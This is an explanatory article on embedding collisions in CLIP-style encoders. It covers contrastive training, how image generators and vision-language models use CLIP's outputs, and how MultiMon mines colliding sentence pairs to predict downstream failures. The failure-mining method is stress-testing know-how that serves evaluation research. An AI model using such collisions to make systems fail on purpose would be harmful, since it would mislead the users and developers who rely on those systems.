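# Searching for embedding collisions in CLIP-style image-text encoders to predict downstream failures

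## Image-text encoders and the systems that depend on them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network encodes images and the other encodes text, each turning its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Training adjusts the two networks to give similar embeddings to an image and a caption that fits it. The encoders proved useful for much more than matching images with captions, and developers began to build other systems on one or the other. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion used the text encoder to process prompts, while vision-language models, language models that answer questions about images, used the image encoder.

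If an encoder gives two sentences with different meanings nearly the same embedding, an image generator built on that encoder has little information to tell them apart. A vision-language model has the same problem with two different photographs whose embeddings nearly match. These pairs are called embedding collisions. They interest people who test AI systems because comparing embeddings is fast, whereas generating images or videos and checking them for errors is slow. Whether a collision predicts a downstream failure depends on what the encoder outputs and which part of that output the system uses.

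### Contrastive training and cosine similarity

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe training CLIP's image and text encoders from scratch on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. For the image encoder, they tried convolutional networks and vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is also a transformer, and it processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest vision transformer in the series, ViT-L/14, uses patches 14 pixels wide. Many other systems use this image encoder and the text encoder trained with it.

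Training runs in batches of $N$ image-caption pairs, with $N$ = 32,768. For each batch CLIP compares every image with every caption, which gives a table of more than a billion similarities, and only the $N$ entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

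It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Length plays no part. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is then

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, so that $s_{ii}$ belongs to a true pair. The first fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. Both approach 1 when true pairs have high similarity and all the other pairings have low similarity. The only supervision, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes, is the identity of the pairs: a caption belongs to an image or it does not,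 and no label marks which word makes a wrong caption wrong.

The remaining symbol, $\tau$, is the temperature. Dividing by a small $\tau$ magnifies differences in cosine before they are converted to probabilities. Radford and colleagues learned $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07, and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, a cosine gap of 0.01 between two captions splits the probability 73 to 27. Two embeddings can therefore be very close and still lead to different decisions, if the system using them is sensitive enough to the direction in which they differ.

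### Pooled embeddings and token-level features

An encoder computes many vectors for each input, and the single vector described so far is a summary of them. In the text encoder, each token has its own vector and can draw information only from the tokens before it. CLIP places a marker at the end of every text, after all the words, so the marker's vector can draw on the whole sentence. Radford and colleagues take this vector from the last layer, normalise it and multiply it by a learned matrix to get the sentence's pooled embedding. In a vision transformer, an extra token called the class token serves the same purpose for an image. The vectors of the individual words and patches are the token-level features. The loss depends only on the pooled embeddings, so it shapes the token-level features indirectly, through their contribution to those embeddings.

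Zero-shot classification, CLIP's first well-known use, relies only on the pooled embeddings. To sort photographs into categories without further training, a user writes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog." for each category, embeds the sentences and the photograph, and picks the sentence with the highest cosine similarity to the photograph. Radford and colleagues' best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, without using any of its 1.28 million training examples. The model did poorly at counting objects in synthetic scenes. If two images collide in the pooled embedding, the classifier has almost no other information for telling them apart.

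Stable Diffusion, by contrast, starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, cross-attention layers blend the prompt's vectors into each region of the picture. The developers' model card, Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 3*, names a fixed, pretrained CLIP ViT-L/14 as the text encoder, and Wolfram's *Stable Diffusion V1* specifies that the generator receives the non-pooled embeddings. Strictly speaking, then, a high cosine similarity between two pooled embeddings describes vectors that this generator never receives.

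In early versions of Stable Diffusion, pooled similarity is closer to the generator's input than the architecture suggests, because of how they pad short prompts. The text encoder works with a fixed length of 77 positions, and Stable Diffusion v1.4 fills the unused ones by repeating the end marker. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) shows that the vectors at these padded positions form a single cluster with the end marker's vector. A ten-token prompt occupies eleven positions, counting the start marker, so 66 of the 77 vectors that reach the generator resemble the one from which CLIP computes the pooled embedding. We can't infer from this count how much weight cross-attention gives them, and the generator still receives the ten word vectors. Stable Diffusion v2.1 pads with a neutral token instead.

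Its successor SDXL uses both kinds of output. According to *Illustrious* (2024), SDXL has two text encoders, CLIP ViT-L and a larger one from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. *HyFL-CLIP* (2026) reports that the generator receives the joined token-level features of both encoders and the pooled embedding of the larger one. *Follow the Flow* (2025) probed SDXL-Turbo, a faster variant, by generating images from the vectors of single tokens. For 55% of the things named in prompts, none of the thing's own tokens produced a recognisable picture of it. The end marker carried information from the full prompt and played what the paper calls an "unusually dominant role". In this family of generators, much of a prompt's meaning seems to pass through the end marker's summary.

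Vision-language models of the LLaVA type use CLIP's image encoder to pass images to a language model. LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, encodes an image with CLIP's ViT-L/14 and multiplies the resulting grid of patch vectors $Z_v$ by a trained matrix, $H_v = W Z_v$, so that each patch vector becomes the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes these vectors as extra tokens in front of the question. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports 576 tokens per image, one for each patch in a 24 by 24 grid.

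In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that receives only the class token. They compared it with an ordinary LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of photographs that differ in whether one object is to the left or right of another. Pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model is right about both photographs, was 68.9% for the ordinary model and 8.7% for the class-token version; guessing gives 25%. For this distinction, at least, the patch vectors contain information that the class token does not make available.

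### What follows from a collision

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, give "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" as an example of two sentences whose embeddings collide. They call this erroneous agreement, and they found the pair with MultiMon, a program that searches collections of text for such pairs. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) applies the same idea to photographs and calls the matches CLIP-blind pairs. Such a pair could be two photographs of a dog that are nearly identical except that the dog faces left in one and right in the other. One of the paper's test questions asks which way a dog is facing.

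A collision requires both high similarity between two embeddings and an independent judgement that the inputs are meaningfully different, since "a couch" and "a sofa" ought to have nearly the same embedding. Ambiguity in a single input is a separate problem. Radford and colleagues point out that "boxer" can name a dog or an athlete. No encoder could tell from the word alone which one the writer meant.

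Let $f$ be the encoder and $g$ the system behind it, which receives $f(x)$ in place of the input $x$. If two inputs collide, so that $f(x) = f(x')$, then $g(f(x)) = g(f(x'))$ for any $g$. When no single output is right for both inputs, the shared output is wrong for at least one of them, though the collision alone doesn't show which. Because this argument requires no knowledge of how $g$ works, Tong and colleagues could look for failures of image and video generators without running them.

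Image generators start from random noise, so the same embedding can give different pictures on different runs. But if two prompts have exactly the same embedding, they also have the same distribution of pictures. If a share $p$ of those pictures fits the first prompt, at most $1-p$ can fit the second, so the error rate averaged over the two prompts is at least 50%. Now consider a two-way question about a pair of images with opposite correct answers. A system that answers "left" with probability $p$ for both images, independently each time, gets both right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. If it always gives the same answer, it gets no pair right but still scores 50% on single images. The class-token LLaVA of Li and colleagues comes close to this pattern, with 44.2% on single images and 8.7% on pairs. A score far below chance on pairs is thus a sign that a system treats the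 two images alike, not that it is worse than guessing.

The proof holds only under conditions that real collisions often fail to meet. One condition is that the embeddings are identical. This does happen. CLIP's text encoder lowercases its input, so "Polish furniture" and "polish furniture" become the same tokens, and no later component can distinguish them. But the pairs that searches return are near matches. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.95, the angle between two vectors is about 18 degrees, and a network trained on enough examples might learn to use a difference of that size. A downstream failure inferred from a near match is therefore a prediction that needs testing.

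The two inputs must also have no acceptable output in common. A picture of a table with five cups could match either of the sentences above, so a generator that draws five cups every time has arguably made no mistake. Prompts that differ only in left versus right are a clearer case, because one picture can't normally match both. The colliding vector also has to be the system's only source of information about the input. A collision between pooled embeddings doesn't meet this condition for a LLaVA-type model, which works from patch vectors, or for newer image generators, which process the prompt with more than one encoder.

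### The encoders of newer systems

Stable Diffusion models up to and including SDXL encoded text only with CLIP or OpenCLIP. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024) describes Stable Diffusion 3, which kept two CLIP text encoders but added T5-XXL, a Google language model trained on text alone rather than on matching captions to images. The generator receives token-level features as well as a pooled vector because, according to the paper, the pooled representation "retains only coarse-grained information about the text input".

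FLUX, a later open generator, separates the two roles more sharply. *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers* (Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. T5 supplies the token vectors, which enter the network in one sequence with the image vectors. CLIP supplies only its pooled embedding, which a small network combines with the current time step $t$ into a vector $y$. This vector rescales and shifts everything in the sequence $s$ uniformly, through $\text{Mod}(s, y) = \alpha(y) \cdot s + \beta(y)$, so CLIP's contribution acts on the whole image at once.

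Starodubcev and colleagues measured CLIP's contribution by setting its vector to zero and generating images for 1,000 short and 1,000 long prompts. They did the same with HiDream-Fast, a generator that pairs CLIP with Meta's language model Llama. For comparison, they also removed T5 or Llama. The scores below come from ImageReward, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image for a given prompt.

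| Generator and prompt length | All encoders | Without CLIP | Without T5 (FLUX) or Llama (HiDream) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX schnell, 10 tokens | 6.2 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| FLUX schnell, 77 tokens | 10.3 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| HiDream-Fast, 10 tokens | 7.9 | 8.1 | −21.5 |
| HiDream-Fast, 77 tokens | 12.8 | 13.0 | −20.8 |

HiDream-Fast does as well without CLIP as with it. FLUX schnell does somewhat worse without CLIP on short prompts, and sentences like the one about the cups are short, so a CLIP collision could still have some influence there. It would have to outweigh the T5 vectors, which may well differ between the two sentences. These results are averages over ordinary prompts, which were not chosen to be close together in CLIP's embedding space. They show that CLIP now matters little to overall quality, so its collisions are unlikely to determine what FLUX draws, though the results don't quite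 rule that out.

Other generators, such as COSMOS (2025), have dropped the pooled text vector altogether. When Starodubcev and colleagues added a CLIP vector to COSMOS, human raters saw no benefit. But they did find a new use for CLIP, which is to take two contrasting descriptions, such as "long hair" and "short hair", compute $y$ for each, and add a multiple of the difference to steer the image toward the first. With this technique, raters preferred the aesthetics of FLUX schnell's images 72% of the time. Collisions would matter here too, because if the two descriptions collide, their difference is close to zero and provides no direction for steering.

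The premise of a shared CLIP bottleneck fits the image generators of 2022 and 2023 well, but it fits many of their successors badly. It has held longer for vision-language models. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) reported that most open vision-language models used CLIP's image encoder off the shelf. *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) describes CLIP image encoders as foundational components of many leading models, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) presents LLaVA's design, a frozen CLIP encoder connected to a language model by a small network, as a minimal template for the field.

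SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP that Li and colleagues count among the widely used encoders, is trained to decide separately whether each image-caption pair matches, rather than to pick the matching caption from a batch. Like CLIP, it compares pooled embeddings by cosine similarity. A vision-language model built on SigLIP still receives the image through one encoder, but a pair that collides in CLIP may not collide in SigLIP, so the search for collisions has to use SigLIP's embeddings. If developers continue training the image encoder together with the language model, its weights change, and pairs that collide in the public version of CLIP may no longer collide.

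## Why contrastive training places different meanings close together

CLIP's loss compares each image with the captions in its batch, and it is close to zero once every image is nearer to its own caption than to the others by a modest margin. The loss has no term that compares two captions directly. Whether the text encoder separates "a table with a few cups" from "a table with many cups" therefore depends on how often such captions appear in the same batch and how much of a scene one vector can represent.

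### A small batch worked through

Suppose a batch has four image-caption pairs, one of them a photograph of a table with a few cups. For illustration, the photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.15 with each of the other three, which describe unrelated scenes. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to caption $j$ for photograph $i$, the photograph's share of the loss is $-\log p_{ii}$, up to a constant factor. The derivative of this term with respect to each cosine gives how strongly training pushes that cosine up or down. At a temperature of 0.01, the lowest CLIP allows, training pushes each wrong caption away from the photograph with strength $100\,p_{ij}$ and pulls the right caption toward it with strength $100\,(1-p_{ii})$.

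A second batch replaces one unrelated caption with "a table with many cups". If the two cup captions collide, the new one also has a cosine of 0.30 with the photograph.

| Caption | Cosine with the photograph | Push in the first batch | Push in the second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a table with a few cups" (correct) | 0.30 | 0.00009 toward | 50 toward |
| "a dog on a beach" | 0.15 | 0.00003 away | 0.000015 away |
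| "a red bus" | 0.15 | 0.00003 away | 0.000015 away |
| "a bowl of soup" | 0.15 | 0.00003 away | absent |
| "a table with many cups" | 0.30 | absent | 50 away |

The photograph's share of the loss is 0.0000009 in the first batch and 0.69 in the second. Only the second batch trains the encoder to separate "few" from "many". The first batch lacks the "many" caption, so that caption's embedding moves only because updates for other captions change weights that all captions share.

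Filling the batch to CLIP's full size with unrelated captions hardly helps. With 32,767 of them at a cosine similarity of 0.15, the right caption still gets 99% of the probability. A large batch also only slightly raises the chance that two similar captions appear together. If CLIP draws its batches at random from 400 million pairs, any other given pair lands in the photograph's batch about once in 12,000 passes through the data. A caption with a thousand near-copies that differ only in the relevant word would appear with one of them about once in twelve passes. Very common captions appear with near-copies more often, but a distinction that rests on one word can easily get very little training.

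Even when two such captions do share a batch, the push fades early. Let $t$ and $t'$ be the embeddings of the two captions and $v$ and $v'$ those of their images, and suppose each image is nearer to its own caption by a margin $g$. Adding the two margins gives $(v-v')\cdot(t-t') = 2g$. Since the squared distance between two unit vectors is $2(1-\cos)$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into

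$$\bigl(1-\cos(v,v')\bigr)\bigl(1-\cos(t,t')\bigr) \ge g^2$$

With a margin of 0.05, the right caption gets 99.3% of the probability and the wrong one gets the rest. At that margin, if the two images have a cosine similarity of 0.90, the two captions can have a cosine similarity as high as 0.975. So an encoder may match both captions correctly and still place them so close together that they look like a collision.

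Images collide partly because captions leave out details that distinguish them. "A dog on the grass" fits a dog facing either way. If the training captions seldom mention the direction, representing it barely lowers the encoder's loss.

Negation causes a different problem, which Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) encountered when preparing their own training data for *Is CLIP ideal?*. A caption such as "An image without a turtle" is true of almost any picture, but the loss treats every other image in the batch as a wrong match for it, which would be correct only if all those images contained turtles. Kang, Song and colleagues instead wrote captions that name one object in the picture and one missing from it, because other images are less likely to fit such captions.

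### One vector for a whole scene

More near-copies in each batch would strengthen the push, but Kang and colleagues argue that the geometry imposes a limit of its own. They imagine an ideal encoder with one unit vector $i(x)$ for each kind of object $x$, and ask where it should put a picture of two objects, $x$ and $y$. The picture's vector $u$ should be similar to both of their vectors and dissimilar to those of all other objects, so they look for the $u$ that maximises

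$$u\cdot i(x) + u\cdot i(y) - \sum_{z \ne x,y} u\cdot i(z) \;=\; u\cdot\Bigl(2\,i(x) + 2\,i(y) - \sum_{\text{all } z} i(z)\Bigr)$$

If the object vectors point evenly in all directions, the last sum is about zero. The best $u$ is then the sum of the two object vectors, scaled back to length 1:

$$i(x,y) = \frac{i(x)+i(y)}{\lVert i(x)+i(y)\rVert}$$

This is the superposition lemma. Attributes get a similar treatment. A red car should still be close to other cars, so the proof models "red" as a small shift of the car's vector toward the text embedding of "red", written $t(\text{red})$. A picture of a red car and a black ball then has a vector proportional to

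$$(1-\delta)\bigl(i(\text{car})+i(\text{ball})\bigr) + p\,t(\text{red}) + q\,t(\text{black})$$

where $\delta$, $p$ and $q$ are small numbers. A black car and a red ball give exactly the same sum, because addition keeps no record of which colour went with which object. Related arguments cover spatial relations and negation. For negation, the ideal conditions force "not $x$" to be the exact opposite of $x$. "Not a car" and "not a ball" would then be only as similar as "car" and "ball", although most things in the world fit both negated descriptions. Kang and colleagues conclude that no embedding space of this kind can represent objects correctly and also get attributes, positions or negation right, and they propose to score token-level features instead of pooled embeddings.

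The proof doesn't seem to support a conclusion that strong. Its starting condition requires only that objects in a picture score higher than absent ones, and many vectors besides the exact midpoint satisfy it. The swapped scenes coincide because the shift for "red" is the same for a car as for a ball. In the paper's simulation, adding random noise to the shift leaves the two scenes nearly parallel, but still not identical. A trained encoder could also use shifts that depend on the object in a regular way, which random noise doesn't imitate.

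The paper's benchmark results are mixed on this point. If swapping attributes gave identical embeddings, CLIP could only guess between the captions. CLIP's ViT-B/32 model scored 22.2% on CLEVR-bind, a test with simple synthetic scenes, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 61.3% on attribute questions about real photographs from the Visual Genome collection, where guessing gives 50%. Some of that advantage may come from captions that are implausible whatever the image shows, but the result is hard to reconcile with a complete loss of the pairing between attributes and objects.

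Superposition also predicts dilution, since the cosine between an equal mixture of $k$ unrelated objects and each object is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight. Kang and colleagues looked for this effect in COCO, a standard collection of photographs with labelled objects, and found that the average cosine between a photograph and the labels of its objects fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, random-noise images were about as close to those labels as the photograph itself. This fits the lemma, though objects in crowded photographs also tend to be small or partly hidden, which could explain some of the decline.

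*Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (Prakash, Oozeer et al., 2026) avoids those complications by using images drawn for the experiment. Each image has three coloured shapes at fixed positions on a white background. There are six possible shapes and seven possible colours, which gives 13,244 combinations. The captions are plain lists such as "blue circle, green star, red pentagon". Given a caption, CLIP ranked the correct image first 3.5% of the time and in the top ten 21.3% of the time. A random choice would be right less than 0.01% of the time, so the embeddings contain a good deal of information about these scenes.

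Prakash and colleagues counted how often the retrieved image had a different shape from the one in the caption, holding colour fixed. Swaps between pentagon and hexagon were the most common, and those between star and triangle and between square and hexagon were also frequent. This is encouraging for anyone searching for collisions, because many of the individual failures seem to come from a few kinds of confusion.

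When the researchers matched all the single-shape captions to all the single-shape images at once, every match was correct, which suggests that errors arise when one vector has to represent several shapes. In a separate test on rendered 3D scenes, they embedded each object's description on its own and averaged the results into one query. The correct image appeared in the top ten for 9.4% of these queries, compared with 23.0% for ordinary CLIP queries.

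The embeddings may retain some of the missing detail in a form that cosine similarity doesn't capture. After Prakash and colleagues fitted a linear map from text embeddings to image embeddings, the correct shape image ranked first 72.3% of the time, up from 3.5%. This result would be weaker evidence if the same pairs were used for both fitting and testing. The paper also reports SigLIP results, but its SigLIP baseline on the shapes matches the CLIP baseline to the last digit, so it would be unwise to treat that baseline as independent evidence that a second encoder confuses the same shapes.

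Distances between the shapes' captions only roughly predicted distances between their images, with an overall correlation of 0.51. The correlation was 0.71 among triangles of different colours but −0.21 among circles, so circle captions that were closer together tended to have images that were farther apart. Finding a collision between two captions therefore doesn't imply that the matching images also collide.

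### Reading a cosine value

In CLIP, two unrelated photographs have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5, so that value does not indicate moderate similarity. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2025) examines the embeddings that the ViT-B/32 model gives to COCO images and captions, before they are scaled to length 1. Images and captions form two separate thin, elongated shells, and two of the 512 coordinates are enough to tell every image from every caption. Neither shell is centred on the origin. The distance from the origin to the centre is 0.94 times the overall spread for images and 1.03 times for captions.

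An estimate of the typical cosine follows from these ratios. Let $m$ be the mean embedding and $\sigma$ the vector of standard deviations. Two unrelated inputs have an average dot product of $\lVert m\rVert^2$, and the average squared length of an embedding is $\lVert m\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma\rVert^2$, so

$$\text{average cosine} \approx \frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma\rVert^2}$$

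This comes to about 0.47 for two images and 0.51 for two captions. If the embeddings were scattered evenly around the origin in 512 dimensions, almost all cosines would lie between −0.13 and 0.13. Cosines between an image and a text are on a different scale again, because the two shells lie in different places. The offset also prevents the superposition lemma from exactly describing CLIP as trained, since the lemma's derivation requires the object vectors to sum to about zero.

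Cosine similarity also varies among unrelated pairs. Levi and Gilboa define an input's conformity as its average cosine with all the other inputs in a collection. On COCO, conformity had a correlation of 0.9998 with the cosine between the input and the mean embedding, so comparing an input with the mean is a good substitute for comparing it with thousands of other inputs. Ordinary scenes that could be anywhere have higher conformity than images of distinctive people or objects.

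In a search, this makes a fixed cosine cut-off stricter for unusual inputs than for generic ones. If two embeddings have nothing in common except the direction of the mean, their cosine is the product of their cosines with the mean. Two generic captions that each have a cosine of 0.85 with the mean would therefore have a cosine of 0.72 with each other, while two unusual captions at 0.55 each would have 0.30. A search that ranks pairs by raw cosine will tend to favour generic inputs, and it may miss unusual pairs that are much closer than unusual pairs normally are.

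Levi and Gilboa attribute the offset to false negatives, which are images and captions in a batch that match but come from different pairs. A caption like "a man standing in a street" may fit several images in a batch of thousands, but the loss penalises the model for confidently matching it to any image other than its own. An embedding near the mean has a similar cosine similarity to all the others, which limits the penalty.

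One test of this idea shifted all the image embeddings toward or away from the origin and recalculated the loss. The loss was lowest near the position that training had produced. Moving the embeddings toward the origin lowered the loss for pairs that CLIP already matched correctly and raised it for those it mismatched, as the explanation predicts. Still, the location of the minimum is weak evidence by itself, because a trained system usually sits near a minimum of its loss whether or not this explanation is right.

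### The dispute over comparing images with images

Searches for colliding images rank pairs by image-to-image cosine, which does not appear in CLIP's loss. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes such cosines unreliable, a problem it calls intra-modal misalignment. If two captions fit the same image equally well, training keeps both at some distance $r$ from the image, where distance means one minus the cosine, but it doesn't fix where they lie relative to each other. The paper says the distance between them can be anything from 0 to $2r$, though for cosine distance the upper limit is actually higher, at $2r(2-r)$. If both captions have a cosine of 0.30 with the image, their cosine with each other could be anywhere from 1 down to −0.82. The same reasoning applies to two images that fit one caption.

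Mistretta and colleagues tested the claim by replacing image-to-image comparisons with text-to-image ones. For each query image, they adjusted an artificial word vector, placed after "a photo of", until the text encoder's output was as close as possible to the image's embedding. They then searched for similar images with this text embedding instead of the original. Retrieval improved across more than fifteen datasets of images and texts. Results got worse when they did the reverse and converted ordinary zero-shot classification into a comparison within one modality. The retrieval benefit was smaller for SLIP, a CLIP-style encoder trained partly with a loss that compares images with images.

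Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, object that the geometric argument ties each image to a single caption, whereas training ties it to many. Let the rows of $X_T$ be the embeddings of $d$ linearly independent captions, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and let $S$ be the table of their cosines with a set of images. If the rows of $X_I$ are the image embeddings, then

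$$S = X_T X_I^{\top} \quad\Rightarrow\quad X_I^{\top} = X_T^{-1} S$$

and the image-to-image cosines are the entries of $X_I X_I^{\top}$. With 512 dimensions, 512 suitable captions are enough to fix the cosine between any two images. An appendix shows that, given enough images and captions, the image-text cosines alone suffice, even if the caption embeddings are unknown.

The algebra contradicts the claim that image-to-image similarities can take any value. It doesn't show that their values are good ones, because it takes the image-text cosines as given and the loss controls many of those only loosely. In the full-sized batch described earlier, an image's cosine with any one unrelated caption could rise from 0.15 to 0.20 with almost no effect on the loss. But the algebra helps explain collisions. Two images with the same cosines to $d$ independent caption embeddings must have the same embedding,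 so a photograph of a dog facing left will collide with one of a dog facing right if none of those captions distinguishes them.

Herzog and Wang also repeated an experiment that had seemed to show misalignment. On a simple collection of cat and dog photographs, CLIP retrieved the right animal with a mean average precision of 99.3 out of 100 for text queries, but only 87.1 for photograph queries. They ran the photograph queries on DINOv2 and DINOv3, which are trained on images without captions, and got 81.8 and 84.3. Because these encoders share the weakness, missing image-to-image training can't explain it. Herzog and Wang instead favor the explanation that a photograph is an ambiguous query. A picture of a tabby on a sofa may reasonably match a dog on a similar sofa, since the query doesn't specify that the match should be by species.

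If ambiguity is the problem, keeping only the part of an embedding that relates to object categories should help. Herzog and Wang took the text embeddings of ImageNet's class names, found the directions in which they vary most, and projected the image embeddings onto those directions. The table gives mean average precision for image-to-image retrieval, averaged over 13 datasets.

| Encoder | Loss compares images with images | Plain cosine | Query converted to text | Projection onto class directions |
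|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | No | 41.6 | 42.9 | 49.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | No | 53.7 | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| SigLIP | No | 57.2 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| SLIP | Yes | 35.6 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
| SigLIP2 | Yes | 58.6 | not tested | 64.4 |

The projection beat the conversion to text for every encoder on which Herzog and Wang tried both, and it helped SigLIP2, the successor to SigLIP, about as much as SigLIP. When the task was to match photographs by weather or time of day, the projection lowered CLIP's score, as the ambiguity account would predict. One result does favour Mistretta and colleagues. Converting to text barely helped SLIP, as they had reported. Herzog and Wang acknowledge that their experiments don't strictly disprove misalignment, but the experiments remove most of the evidence for it, and ambiguity looks like the better explanation of the retrieval results.

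If misalignment is real, a search that ranks image pairs by cosine produces a largely accidental ranking, and a middling value such as 0.7 carries little information. Pairs at the very top would still matter, because a system that reads only the pooled embedding receives nearly the same input for both images, whatever made the embeddings similar. Such pairs would also be likely, since no term in the loss keeps two images apart.

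According to Herzog and Wang, a high cosine similarity means that two images have nearly the same relation to every caption. Visibly different images with a high cosine similarity should then differ mostly in ways that captions rarely describe, such as the direction a dog faces. Their results are also a reason for some care with the reference model, the second encoder that a search uses to check whether two images really differ. DINO's similarities mix species, pose and background as CLIP's do, so a low DINO similarity shows that two images differ somehow, but not that the difference would matter to anyone asking a question about them.

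## Searching a text corpus for colliding sentences

MultiMon searches a corpus of human-written sentences for pairs that CLIP embeds almost identically but a second encoder embeds differently. A language model then describes the kinds of difference that these pairs have in common, and each description can be used to write new pairs. The published results are for CLIP's text encoder and 2023 language models, but the procedure can be applied to any encoder and any corpus.

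### Mining the pairs

Tong and colleagues searched two corpora, 616,767 photograph captions from MS-COCO and 157,351 short sentences from SNLI, a dataset written for research on logical inference. The reference model is DistilRoBERTa, a small encoder trained on text without images. For two sentences $x$ and $x'$, let $c(x,x')$ be the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings and $r(x,x')$ that of their DistilRoBERTa embeddings. MultiMon drops every pair with $r \ge 0.7$ and returns the 150 remaining pairs with the highest $c$, few enough to fit in a single language-model prompt.

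A corpus of four sentences has six pairs. The similarities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Pair | CLIP similarity | DistilRoBERTa similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a couch by a window" / "a sofa by a window" | 0.97 | 0.93 | dropped |
| "a table with a few cups" / "a table with many cups" | 0.95 | 0.62 | rank 1 |
| "a table with a few cups" / "a couch by a window" | 0.60 | 0.18 | rank 2 |
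| "a table with a few cups" / "a sofa by a window" | 0.59 | 0.17 | rank 3 |
| "a table with many cups" / "a couch by a window" | 0.58 | 0.16 | rank 4 |
| "a table with many cups" / "a sofa by a window" | 0.57 | 0.15 | rank 5 |

The couch and the sofa have the highest CLIP similarity, so the search would return them first without the reference model. The other five pairs all pass the filter, and the search ranks them by CLIP similarity. It sets no minimum similarity, so a user who asked for two pairs here would also get a table paired with a couch. This hardly matters in a large corpus, which has plenty of close pairs to fill the list.

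A corpus of $N$ sentences has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so 10,000 sentences make 49,995,000. Each encoder runs only once per sentence, and comparing a pair then only requires the cosine between its two embeddings. With 512 numbers per embedding, the 50 million cosines take about 26 billion multiplications, which a graphics card finishes in less than a second. The COCO captions make 190 billion pairs, and storing all their cosines at four bytes each would take about 760 gigabytes, so a program has to work through them in blocks and keep only the best pairs as it goes.

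Generating outputs is far slower. Some of the systems Tong and colleagues tested needed more than a minute per output. At one minute each, generating outputs for 10,000 sentences takes about a week, and then someone has to check them. MultiMon skips both steps by treating a shared embedding as evidence of a failure, but the failure remains a prediction until someone generates the outputs.

*MetaLogic* (2025) describes a test for the opposite problem, in which prompts with the same meaning produce inconsistent images. It creates pairs of logically equivalent prompts that differ in grammar, and it must generate an image from each prompt to check for inconsistencies, all of which count as errors. A collision search would miss these errors because it looks only for sentences with different meanings but similar embeddings.

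Tong and colleagues report 33,922 colliding pairs in SNLI and 2,131,440 in COCO, but they don't state the CLIP similarity threshold they used. That is about one pair in 365,000 for SNLI and one in 89,000 for COCO. Collisions are rare among random pairs, but a large corpus still contains many of them because the number of pairs grows with the square of the corpus size.

The 150 pairs that reach the language model are a tiny and unrepresentative sample, because they come from the extreme top of the ranking, which favours generic captions. They may also be repetitive. For example, 18 captions that all collide with one another make 153 pairs, enough to fill the whole list with variations on one scene. The published algorithm does not spread the selection over different subjects. Letting each sentence appear only once would be a simple way to do this.

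### From pairs to categories

The prompt for the second step contains the mined pairs, a statement that an embedding model encodes them very similarly, and a request for general types of failure. The descriptions must be specific enough that someone could reliably produce new examples, and must cover differences that matter in images or videos. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Models with Language Models*, by Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, calls the answers systematic failures. The released code is less automatic than the paper describes, because its instructions have the user paste the mined pairs into this prompt by hand.

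The researchers gave the prompt three times to each of three language models and pooled each model's answers. GPT-4 named 14 categories, Claude v1.3 named 11 and GPT-3.5 named 8. GPT-4 then wrote 82 new pairs for every description, in two batches of 41, the most it would produce in one reply. A new pair counts as a success if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88, a cut-off the researchers chose after a separate test with generated images. The table gives the success rate for each category, and a dash means that the language model did not name that category.

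| Category | What differs, for example | GPT-4's description | Claude's description | GPT-3.5's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | a car stopping or not stopping | 100% | 95.1% | 89.0% |
| Quantifiers | many or few apples in a bowl | 98.7% | 43.9% | – |
| Temporal differences | a flower that blooms or will bloom | 96.2% | 98.7% | – |
| Semantic roles | who teaches whom | 91.5% | 98.6% | – |
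| Absence or presence | a landscape with or without a river | 91.5% | 96.1% | – |
| Spatial relations | a cat on top of a car or underneath it | 89.6% | 81.4% | 87.8% |
| Subtle differences | a curious or a scared cat | 86.6% | 93.9% | 79.5% |
| Numerical differences | two or four children | 72.0% | – | 68.5% |
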